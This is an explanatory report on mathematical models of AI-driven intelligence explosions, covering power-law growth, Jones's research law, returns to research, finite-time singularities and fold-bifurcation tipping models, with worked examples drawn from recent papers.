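# Modelling sudden transitions in the growth of self-improving AI

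## What counts as a sudden transition in a growing system

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The process behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. Computer scientists have written equations for this feedback loop since the 1980s, and economists have recently begun to do so too. They mostly want to find the condition under which the loop keeps accelerating progress rather than giving it a temporary boost.

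In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. Others, including the British government's AI Security Institute in its *Technical primer*, use the term only for full automation. The broad sense suits modelling better, because a model has to cover the period before full automation as well as full automation itself. A *software* intelligence explosion is one in which computing hardware stays fixed and all the gains come from better algorithms, data and code. It gets most of the attention because it could happen fastest. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

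### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine would design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Ultraintelligent machines would from then on design all the others, and Good declined to guess what principles they would devise.

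The argument needs three premises:

1. Machines can design machines, at least as well as people do.
2. Each machine designs a successor better than itself.
3. The gains continue, and don't shrink so fast that the whole run stalls.

Good argued for the first claim. He introduced the other two through the word "explosion", and as Ord notes, he only implied that the design step repeats, with each system building the next.

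The third premise does not follow from the second. Suppose the first machine beats human designers by 10 points on some scale, its successor adds 5 more, the next one 2.5, and so on. Every machine in the series is better than its maker, but the total lead over human designers never exceeds 20 points.

Growth models can help here. A modeller assumes that machines can do research and that better machines do more of it, specifies how much harder each further improvement becomes, and works out whether the gains lead to a surge or fizzle out. Equations can't establish that machines are able to do the research, which requires evidence from inside the laboratories.

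In late 2026 the first premise is partly true of AI research. According to the AI Security Institute, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) write and run code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude writes over 80 per cent of its new code. Agents seem weaker at invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to devise a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen, and the best attempts achieved 15 per cent of its gain. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and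 October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

People who agree on facts like these still interpret them differently. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where some experts saw the beginnings of Good's loop and others saw better office tools, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably getting close to it. We need to know what sort of threshold this is to understand their claim.

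### Growth laws, starting from a bank account

Suppose an account holds £100 and pays 5 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The balance grows at £5 a year at first, and at £10 a year once it reaches £200. If A is the balance and Ȧ (read "A-dot") is its rate of change, then Ȧ = 0.05A. An equation like this, which gives a quantity's rate of change in terms of its current size, is a *differential equation*. The balance grows exponentially, which means that its percentage growth rate stays constant and it doubles every 13.9 years.

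Now let the bank raise the interest rate as the balance grows.

| Interest rate | Years taken by the first four doublings | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 13.9, 13.9, 13.9, 13.9 | exponential |
| 5%, then 5 points more after each doubling | 13.9, 6.9, 4.6, 3.5 | super-exponential, finite on every date |
| 5%, then twice the rate after each doubling | 13.9, 6.9, 3.5, 1.7 | super-exponential, infinite before year 28 |

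Growth is *super-exponential* when its percentage rate keeps rising, as it does in both of the lower accounts. In the middle account, the doubling times shrink to a half, a third, a quarter of the first one, and so on. Their sum has no upper limit, so the balance is finite on any date. In the bottom account, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Those times add up to 27.7 years, by which point the account has doubled infinitely often.

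A *finite-time singularity* is a date at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite, and *hyperbolic* growth is the standard kind of growth that leads to one. The continuous version of the bottom account is Ȧ = kA², where A is the balance, k is a constant, and the interest rate rises in proportion to the balance. *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026), a preprint on tipping points and AI, uses this equation with k = 1 as its simplest example of a runaway, and notes that the date of the singularity depends on the starting value. Doubling that value halves the time until the singularity.

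Something close to hyperbolic growth has occurred in practice. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, which is the rule of the bottom account. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts how von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population in 1960. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without a singularity.

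Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. A singularity in an AI model should be read as a date before which some factor the model leaves out must start to limit growth. The model may still describe much of the growth before then correctly. Chan and colleagues mention two such factors for AI, which are that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited.

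Economists usually cover the whole range with a single formula, the power law

Ȧ = kA^p

in which p is the *growth exponent*. At p = 0 growth is a straight line. At p = ½ it is quadratic, at p = 1 exponential, and at any p above 1 hyperbolic. The middle account in the table fits no value of p at all, which turns out to matter a good deal for anyone who wants to argue from faster-than-exponential growth to a singularity.

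### Resting states and stability

Other models describe quantities that stay constant until something disturbs them. Suppose the bank charges £10 a year on the 5 per cent account. At a balance of £200, the interest exactly covers the charge and the balance stays the same, so £200 is a *resting state*, or equilibrium. It is unstable because with a pound more, the interest exceeds the charge and the balance keeps growing, while with a pound less, the balance slowly shrinks. If instead the customer pays in £10 a year and the bank takes 5 per cent of the balance, £200 becomes a *stable* resting state, and any higher or lower balance drifts back to it. The usual picture is a ball, which is stable at the bottom of a valley and unstable on top of a hill.

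Changing a parameter, such as the yearly charge, usually only moves the resting state. At certain critical values, though, the number of resting states or their stability changes, and mathematicians call this a *bifurcation*. The most important kind here is the *fold*, in which a valley and the hilltop next to it merge and vanish, so the ball has to roll somewhere else.

Stability can also be defined for a system that keeps changing. A balance that grows forever has no resting state, but its path is stable if a small disturbance fades over time and unstable if the disturbance grows.

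### The research law

To use any of this for AI one needs a law for how research turns into progress. Several of the recent models borrow theirs from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for whole economies:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the *technology level*. For AI, it usually means how much AI research a unit of computing power yields. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The dispute over explosions is largely about the two exponents.

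λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way and repeat each other's work, so twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much. At λ = 0.6, doubling the workforce raises the output of research by about half.

β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of growth into a percentage rate, δL^λ/A^β. If the workforce stays the same, each doubling of A halves that rate when β = 1, and cuts it by about a quarter when β = 0.4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples from AI. Developers can strip the duplicated text out of their training data, or correct the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data, and each of these gains is available once.

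If the number of researchers L is constant, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so A grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones explained the steady growth of real economies by arguing that better technology had allowed the population, and with it the number of researchers, to grow exponentially.

Automation changes what L is. When AI does all of the research, the labour available is the computing power C devoted to it, multiplied by the amount of research each unit of computing power yields:

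L = C × A

Put that into the research law and it becomes

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, growth again follows the power law, with the growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. A higher A still makes the next discovery harder, as it did before automation, but it now also supplies more researchers. The exponent p exceeds 1 when the effect of the extra researchers outweighs the added difficulty, which happens when λ is larger than β.

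"Intelligence explosion" is an odd name for what this model describes, because the same computers run more and more researchers but nothing in the equation makes any of them more intelligent. Ord calls it a labour explosion. He treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Chan and colleagues would like A to measure both efficiency and capability, but admit that nobody yet knows how to weigh one against the other.

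Many authors state the condition as a ratio, the *returns to research*, r = λ/β, which is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This interpretation comes from the case where the workforce L grows exponentially and the technology level A grows at a constant percentage rate. That rate, δL^λ/A^β, is constant only if L^λ and A^β grow in proportion, so A doubles λ/β times whenever L, and with it cumulative research effort, doubles.

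Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example in which one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same hardware can then run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling requires 6 papers and the one after that 18. The three doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they require only 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite in month eight. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The dividing line, r = 1, is where each doubling requires exactly twice as many papers as the last.

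Ord writes r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is p in the formulas above. In this report, r is λ/β. Both p and r pass 1 when λ = β, but they usually differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, p is 1.2 and r is 1.5. If β rises to 0.8, p is 0.8 and r is 0.75. They are also equal when β = 1, so a numerical check at that value won't reveal a mix-up.

### Four things called "sudden"

Writers on this subject describe at least four different events as sudden, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

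One possible transition occurs when the growth exponent, p, passes 1. Below 1, growth slows in percentage terms, while above 1 it leads to a singularity. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, the same condition determines whether growth rates keep rising and whether the technology level becomes infinite. But a sharp threshold in a parameter need not produce a sudden jump over time. Suppose a technology level starts out growing at 50 per cent a year, with continuous compounding. At p = 1.01, it becomes infinite after 200 years. Over the first ten years it grows 169-fold, compared with 132-fold at p = 0.99, so someone living through that decade would struggle to tell the two cases apart. At p = 1.4, the singularity arrives after five years. How far p exceeds 1 therefore matters at least as much as whether it does. Forethought states explicitly that its case for an explosion involves no discontinuous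 jumps, only ordinary improvements that feed back into research.

One possible transition is for the *loop gain* to pass 1. The loop gain is how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces after a trip round the feedback loop, net of growing difficulty. If the gain is 0.9, an improvement of 1 leads to another 0.9, then 0.81, and the total levels off at 10. If it is 1.1, every round is bigger than the last. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning about infections, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, therefore speaks of a reproduction number for AI. In his model the crossing is smooth, and a loop that has just begun to amplify itself may look like ordinary acceleration. Fast progress doesn't show that the gain is above 1 either, since a laboratory with enough money and computing power can move quickly with a gain below 1.

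For fully automated research, the loop gain equals r. If progress is measured by the logarithm of A, the strength of the feedback is λ and the rate at which research gets harder is β, so Burtsev's reproduction number, the ratio of the two, is λ/β. Loop gain is more general because it also applies while people still do part of the work, and it can rise and fall over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how AI could speed up one component of the training process, accelerating overall progress until the component that AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck and the "growth spurt" ends. The *generation time* is how long one trip round the loop takes, and the *runway* is how far capability can rise before the gain drops back below 1.

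The kind of transition closest to the everyday meaning of "sudden" is a fold, in which a resting state vanishes. Under a slow, steady push, the system can stay quiet for a long time and then move rapidly. *A Unified Framework* applies this picture to AI, with capability as a ball resting in a valley and growing computing power, data and investment as the force that tilts the ground until the ball rolls out. The ball may come to rest in another valley further on. The preprint offers this as an analogy and doesn't fit its capability variable to any measurements of AI, so it can show what a fold would look like but not that AI progress contains one.

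Finally, a test score can jump even when the underlying ability improves gradually. Suppose each task on a test has twenty steps, and a model gets credit only if all twenty are right. A model that gets 90 per cent of steps right, with independent errors, will pass 12 per cent of the tasks. At 99 per cent, it will pass 82 per cent. Anthropic reports that models' scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing bugs in real software, rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. A climb like that could come from a change in the pace of AI research or just from the way the test awards marks, and it can happen with p and the loop gain both well below 1.

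## The view that returns above one produce an explosion

The best-known case for a software intelligence explosion rests on one number, the returns to research, r. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this case for the research organisation Forethought in March 2025, and Chan and colleagues made it again with newer figures in September 2026. The later paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the two papers aren't independent.

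The argument starts from the point when AI can do every task in AI software research as well as the people who do it now. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained such a system can use the same computers to run many copies. In 2025 Forethought estimated the number at hundreds of thousands for the models of the time, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues base their estimate on tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI agents used about 500,000 on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of 20 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues widen the estimate to a range of 2 million to 200 million.

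These figures assume that an expert-level system needs about as much computing power to run as today's models do, and Forethought points out that it may need far more. If the first such system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies will do the work of a few thousand people.

A workforce of millions would speed up research immediately. Forethought's rough guess is that the efficiency of AI software, which was doubling about every six months, would then double every month or two. Progress could still slow afterwards, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Whether it slows or accelerates depends on r. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and progress keeps accelerating as long as r stays above 1.

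Forethought considers an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and people don't step in to prevent it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate that roughly a year and a half after full automation, AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is now. Five weeks would then bring as much progress as a year does today, which would meet their definition of an intelligence explosion.

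The model starts from the research law and leaves out any shortage of computing power or data. AI does all the research, and research labour rises in proportion to the technology level A. The exponents are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI, which have wide margins of error. The growth exponent p is then 1.39. The returns to research r also happen to be 1.39, because β is so close to 1. The starting pace is one doubling every 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone raise the efficiency of training.

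When p is 1.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and sum the lengths of the doublings (4.5 months, 3.4, 2.6 and so on) to get 17 months.

Their sum holds the growth rate fixed during each doubling, but in the equation the rate rises continuously. The exact solution grows slightly faster and also gives the date at which the model fails.

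### Solving the growth law

The law is Ȧ = cA^p, where c is a constant. Let A₀ be the starting level and g the starting growth rate, so that g = cA₀^(p−1). The first step is to move everything that contains A to one side:

dA / A^p = c dt

Adding up both sides from the start to time t gives, for any p other than 1,

(A^(1−p) − A₀^(1−p)) / (1 − p) = ct

and solving for A gives

A = A₀ × [1 + (1 − p)gt]^(1/(1−p))

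When p is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and A eventually grows as a power of time. That power is 2 at p = ½ and 10 at p = 0.9. The percentage growth rate falls towards zero, but even in this "fizzle" A rises without limit.

When p equals 1, the formula would divide by zero. The original equation then becomes Ȧ = gA, which describes ordinary compound interest, and its solution is A = A₀e^(gt).

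When p is above 1, the term (1 − p)gt is negative, so the bracket shrinks. It reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, at

t* = 1 / ((p − 1)g)

Before the singularity at time t*, the growth rate is g / (1 − t/t*), where g is its starting value. The rate has only doubled halfway to the singularity, but it reaches ten times its starting value after 90 per cent of the time and a hundred times after 99 per cent.

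Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, which corresponds to a growth rate of 0.154 a month. With p = 1.39, the model reaches infinity after 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.7 months, and the tenfold rise in pace comes at month 15. Their own calculation gives 17 months, which is slightly after the exact solution of their equation reaches infinity. The difference hardly matters for a forecast of "about 1.5 years", but the model breaks down less than two months after the tenfold acceleration.

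Here is A as a multiple of its starting level for four values of p, all with the same starting growth rate.

| Month | p = 0.90 | p = 1.00 | p = 1.05 | p = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| 6 | 2.42 | 2.52 | 2.58 | 3.14 |
| 12 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 26 |
| 16.7 | 9.8 | 13 | 15.5 | infinite |

The effect of crossing the critical exponent is undetectable at first. Growth is slowing permanently in the model with p = 0.90, while the model with p = 1.05 is heading for a singularity, yet after six months they are only 6 per cent apart. Real measurements are much less precise than that. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. Over half a year, that range implies a gain of anywhere from 1.3-fold to 2.3-fold.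 The model with p = 1.05 takes almost eleven years to reach its singularity, and for most of that time an observer could reasonably call its growth exponential.

The timetable given by the formula for t* also depends on λ. Growth speeds up if and only if r exceeds 1, but how quickly it does so depends on p − 1, which equals λ − β, or λ(1 − 1/r). A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. Ord, following Jones, keeps λ at 1 or below to allow for duplicated effort, and Chan and colleagues themselves list such duplication among the frictions. If r stays at 1.39 and λ drops to 1, the tenfold rise takes 21 months instead of 15. At λ = 0.5 it takes 42 months, which gives much more warning, though progress still accelerates in every case.

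A faster starting pace, however, would bring the explosion sooner. Chan and colleagues start from today's doubling time, which assumes that full automation brings no immediate boost. If automation had already cut the first doubling to one month, as Forethought thinks it might, the model with p = 1.39 would blow up after 3.7 months. The time to every other point in the model would shrink in the same proportion.

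### A test that works for any growth law

AI progress may not follow a power law at all. Ord therefore considers the general law Ȧ = f(A), where f can be any rule that gives a positive speed at every level. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA divided by the speed f(A). Adding up the steps from the starting level all the way to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

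A singularity occurs exactly when this integral is finite. For f(A) = cA^p, the integral gives the same t* as before when p is above 1, and is infinite when p is at or below 1.

The test makes sense of the bank account that earned 5 points more interest after each doubling. If the rate rises smoothly between doublings, it is proportional to the logarithm of the balance, measured in suitable units, so the growth law is

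Ȧ = kA log A

The percentage growth rate, k log A, rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. To solve the equation, let B = log A. The rate of change of B is Ȧ/A, which equals kB, so B grows exponentially. A is therefore the exponential of an exponential, which soon becomes enormous but stays finite at every date. The integral gives the same result, since the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which grows extremely slowly but has no upper limit.

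Growth that follows A log A can be very hard to distinguish from growth that reaches a singularity. Suppose an A log A law starts at 0.154 a month and at first accelerates exactly as fast as the power law with p = 1.39. After six months, A log A has reached 3.0 times its starting level and the power law 3.1 times. After 16.7 months, the power law reaches infinity, while A log A is at 82 times its starting level. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from returns over a finite stretch of growth without strong assumptions about the form of the law. Returns above 1 are only limited evidence for a singularity, because the integral depends on how f behaves as A goes to infinity.

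Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did most to popularise "the singularity", preferred A log A to the power laws. According to Ord, he thought it more plausible because it avoids the vertical asymptote, and he believed that the long-run data on technology already showed double-exponential growth. He found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Ord suggests how such a law might arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises in proportion to log A because they learn a little from each other's work, then total output is proportional to A log A. But a logarithm grows so slowly that almost any other effect outweighs it. If ideas get even slightly harder to find, so that the law becomes A^0.99 log A, the growth rate eventually falls. If the exponent is instead slightly above one, as in A^1.01 log A, the law again produces a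 singularity. Among continuous growth laws, then, there is only a narrow gap between exponential and singular growth.

### Where an exponent above one could come from

Two papers try to derive singular growth from assumptions about AI. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, divides history into two stages. While people do the engineering, AI improves at a percentage rate proportional to human intelligence, which is constant, so growth is exponential. Once AI becomes the better engineer, its own level replaces human intelligence in the equation, which becomes Ȧ = kA².

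As an illustration, Kendiukhov measured AI by computer speed, doubling every 18 months, and supposed that people were 100 times ahead in 2019. AI then catches up after ten years, and the singularity follows 2.2 years later. A tenfold error in the size of the gap moves the date by only five years, and the exponent matters far more. In the research law, p = 2 means that λ exceeds β by 1, so if λ is at most 1, ideas can't be getting harder to find. Kendiukhov regards the resulting date of around 2030 as a lower bound, and allows that the exponent might be smaller or the law logarithmic.

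Kendiukhov also added random fluctuations to the model. In one set of simulations lasting 200 periods, the explosions came anywhere from about period 25 to period 200, and some runs had none. Stronger fluctuations also made hyperbolic growth look exponential, which is another reason to expect the early stages of a runaway to be hard to recognise.

Another variant does not require the engineers to improve. In this variant, economic output speeds up AI progress and AI speeds up output growth, with each growing at a rate proportional to the product of the two. If one stayed constant, the other would grow exponentially. When both grow, they reach infinity in finite time.

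Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, generalise this kind of feedback and prove two results that don't require knowing the exact growth law. First, suppose that capability A, once past some level, always grows at a rate of at least aA^p, with a positive and p above 1. Then from any level A₁ beyond that point, it becomes infinite within a time of A₁^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)), which is how long it would take if the growth rate were exactly aA^p. Second, if capability never grows faster than a bounded multiple of some f(A) for which the integral of 1/f diverges, there can be no singularity.

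They then treat the exponent as a sum of parts. One part comes from algorithms, because more capable AI finds better ones. Others come from resources such as computing power, data and energy, if better AI attracts more of them. Each resource adds an amount equal to how strongly progress depends on it multiplied by how strongly it responds to better AI. The "critical manifold" is their name for all the combinations of technology and policy at which the total is exactly 1. Singular growth is possible only when the total is above 1, and physical limits could still prevent it.

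The simplest case is the research law with computing power fixed, where the manifold is the line λ = β. If computing power instead grows as A^v, because better AI earns money that buys chips, the growth exponent p becomes 1 + λ(1 + v) − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, software alone gives p = 0.8 and growth slows down. If computing power rises with the square root of A, so that v = 0.5, p becomes 1.1. A returns figure below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out an explosion in which hardware also grows. So Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely if hardware isn't constant.

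Jafari and colleagues' formula for the manifold is flawed because it measures how resources respond to invested capital, while the feedback loop depends on how they respond to capability. The two responses are the same only if capital grows in proportion to capability. The idea of a total exponent still holds, but estimating it would require measuring how resources respond to capability.

### What the proponents say about infinity

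None of these authors expects AI to become infinitely capable. Chan and colleagues say that the growth models break down in the limit, and that economists have checked them only against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates of an intelligence explosion. In their timetable, the pace has already risen tenfold when about a tenth of the time to the singularity remains. Their conclusion therefore requires the equation to hold only until that tenfold rise.

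Kendiukhov defends the infinity as a useful idealisation. It marks the approximate date of a change of regime, even if nobody can describe the regime that follows. It also removes the need to agree on how capable an AI would have to be before the word "singularity" applied, because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold anyone might propose. This second advantage holds only in the equation, since a real surge would stop at some level, which might be below a given threshold.

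*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) is more sceptical. It accepts that recursive self-improvement could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, but calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. According to the paper, friction in natural systems typically turns such growth into an S-curve well before any singularity. It adds that nobody knows where friction would set in for automated AI research.

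### What the argument needs besides r above one

The formula for p holds only after full automation. Before that, people still do some of the work and their numbers don't grow with A, so r above 1 doesn't guarantee acceleration.

Labour also has to rise in proportion to A. If A measures how efficiently a model runs, this follows almost by arithmetic, since a model that needs half as much compute to run gives twice as many researchers. But the existing estimates of r use the efficiency of *training*. Developers mostly use more efficient training to build more capable models, and it is unclear how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. Chan and colleagues call their assumption of strict proportion "potentially questionable".

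The argument can hold even if research labour is not strictly proportional to A. If labour grows as A^s, the growth exponent p becomes 1 + sλ − β, which stays above 1 only while s is greater than β/λ, or 1/r. With Chan and colleagues' figures, s must exceed 0.72, so doubling A would have to increase research labour by at least 65 per cent. They also point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case labour would grow more than proportionally with A.

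An explosion also requires enough room for software to improve before it reaches its limits. The growth rate is proportional to A^(p−1), so raising it tenfold requires A to rise by a factor of 10^(1/(p−1)). That factor is about 370 at p = 1.39, 100,000 at p = 1.2, and 10^20 at p = 1.05, which is hard to believe of any software on fixed hardware. In the model, A goes to infinity even if the exponent is only slightly above 1, but software would almost certainly reach its limits before anyone noticed much acceleration. The 370-fold gain needed at p = 1.39 sounds attainable, since A would rise that much in just over three years if it kept doubling every 4.5 months, with no acceleration at all.

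Both groups accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches what is physically possible on a given stock of hardware. Forethought sees no good reason to expect that limit to be just above the level of the first fully automated system. Humans are presumably just the first creatures on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. Forethought also expects training such a system to take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests that learning could become much more efficient. These are reasons to think that software could improve a lot before reaching the limit, but they don't establish how much.

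The timetable also depends on r staying roughly constant along the runway. Forethought bases its case for this partly on evidence from other technologies. In industries from aerospace to shipbuilding, costs have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, and for transistors and solar panels the pattern has lasted for decades. Similarly, in whole economies, research effort has grown exponentially while income per person has grown exponentially at a slower rate. Most of this evidence is indirect, since the industrial curves track production while r is about research, and Forethought concedes that the apparent regularity could be an artefact.

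The equation also includes only two limits on research, a shortage of good ideas and a shortage of researchers. It leaves out everything else that might slow research, such as the computing power for experiments, the supply of data and the months it takes to train a new model. To account for limited computing power, Forethought lowers its best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

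However, a year of very fast progress doesn't require r above 1. In Forethought's example with r = 0.7, where the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, to a year of recent progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined, though it would start from systems already able to do all of AI research. Whether r exceeds 1 determines what happens in later years.

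## The view that AI progress could tip from one state to another

In the growth laws of the last section, capability always rises, and people disagree only about whether the rise speeds up. The tipping view instead starts with a system held in place by some restraint. Outside pressure builds for a long time with little effect until the restraint fails, and then the system moves a long way by itself.

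The climate scientist Lenton (2025), in *Why some tipping points may be positive for the planet*, gives the example of leaning back on a chair. At the balance point, a small nudge can leave you on the floor. The balance point is an unstable resting state, like the top of a hill, and the chair tips because the sitter goes past it. A system can also tip without being pushed over the hill if the hilltop moves towards it, as happens in a fold.

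### A valley that flattens

A ball sits in a valley full of thick honey. The honey makes the ball's speed proportional to the slope, so the ball stops wherever the ground is level. To its right is a low hill, and beyond the hill the ground falls away. Someone slowly lifts the left side of the landscape. The lowest point of the valley shifts right, the top of the hill shifts left, and the valley gets shallower. At a critical tilt, the two points meet. With any more tilt, the ground slopes downhill all the way and the ball has to roll.

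The mathematics near the meeting point is the same for almost every system with a fold. Let Z be the ball's distance from that point, and let μ (mu) be the amount by which the push exceeds its critical value. At the fold itself the ball's speed is zero, because it is still a resting state. The rate at which speed changes with position is also zero. That rate is negative at a valley floor and positive on a hilltop, and here the two have just merged. So if we write the speed as a series in Z, the constant and the Z term both vanish, which leaves the extra push and the Z² term:

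Ż = μ + αZ²

The constant α measures how sharply the speed curves upwards on either side of the fold. When μ is negative, the ball has a stable resting point at Z = −√(−μ/α) and an unstable one at Z = +√(−μ/α). These points approach each other as μ rises and merge at μ = 0. When μ is positive, the right-hand side is never zero, so the ball can't rest anywhere.

To find out how the ball moves after that, collect the terms in Z on one side, as with the power law, and integrate. If we start the clock when the ball passes Z = 0, the solution is

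Z = √(μ/α) × tan(√(αμ) × t)

The tangent goes from minus infinity to plus infinity while the angle inside it increases by π, so the whole passage takes π/√(αμ). With α = 1 and μ = 0.01, that is about 31 time units. The ball spends 25 of them moving slowly from Z = −0.3 to Z = 0.3, and in the last unit it goes from Z = 1 to infinity. A smaller excess push makes the slow stretch longer, and at μ = 0.0001 the passage takes 314 units.

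We can learn very little from this infinity, because the equation describes only the ground near the fold, and where the ball ends up depends on the rest of the landscape.

### A cubic model of AI

*A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* supplies the rest of the landscape for AI. The June 2026 preprint calls its two shape parameters p and q. Since p already stands for the growth exponent here, they become b and h:

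Ẋ = F − aX(1 − bX)(1 − hX)

X is AI capability, and b is larger than h. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

Ẋ = F − aX + a(b + h)X² − abhX³

The F term is the outside push from growing computing power, data, deployment and investment. The −aX term stands for difficulties that hold AI back. The X² term is the feedback loop, in which capability adds to its own growth. It is negligible when X is small and overtakes the −aX term as X grows. The X³ term stands for limits such as energy, hardware, regulation and diminishing returns, which matter most at high capability.

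Without any push, capability X has stable equilibria at 0 and 1/h, with an unstable equilibrium between them at 1/b.

Setting h = 0 leaves out the limits on growth, which removes the X³ term and the second valley. Once X is large, the equation is then close to Ẋ = abX², a power law with a growth exponent of 2, so X reaches a singularity, becoming infinite in finite time. If h is above zero, however small, the X³ term eventually outweighs the X² term, and capability settles near 1/h instead of becoming infinite.

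Growth with a ceiling and growth without one can look the same until very late, though. The preprint compares them for a = 1, b = 0.95 and a push 0.02 above the critical value. With h = 0, capability goes from the fold point to infinity in 11.396 time units. With h = 0.001, there is a ceiling near 1,000, and capability gets a third of the way there in 11.404 units. So someone watching the early part of the surge could not tell whether it had a limit.

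### A worked example

Take a = 1, b = 1 and h = 0.1, and raise the push slowly from zero.

| Push F | Lower valley | Hilltop | Upper valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 10.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 10.0 |
| 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | none | none | 10.0 |

The lower valley and the hilltop merge when F is about 0.24 and X is about 0.49. Capability then climbs to about 10, a twentyfold jump, even though F has hardly changed. If F stays at 0.25, capability takes about 25 time units to go from 0 to 1, and then only 2.4 to go from 1 to 9.

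Suppose the people in charge now become alarmed and cut the push back to zero. The landscape returns to the one in the first row of the table, but capability stays at 10 because it is in the upper valley. This is *hysteresis*, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. To remove the upper valley, people would have to lower F to about −12.6, pushing against AI about fifty times as hard as they had pushed for it.

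With no push, the hilltop is at X = 1, so capability below 1 slides back to zero. Cutting the push completely would therefore prevent the jump if it were done before capability reached 1. In this example, that leaves about 25 time units to make the cut, and very little seems to be happening during most of them.

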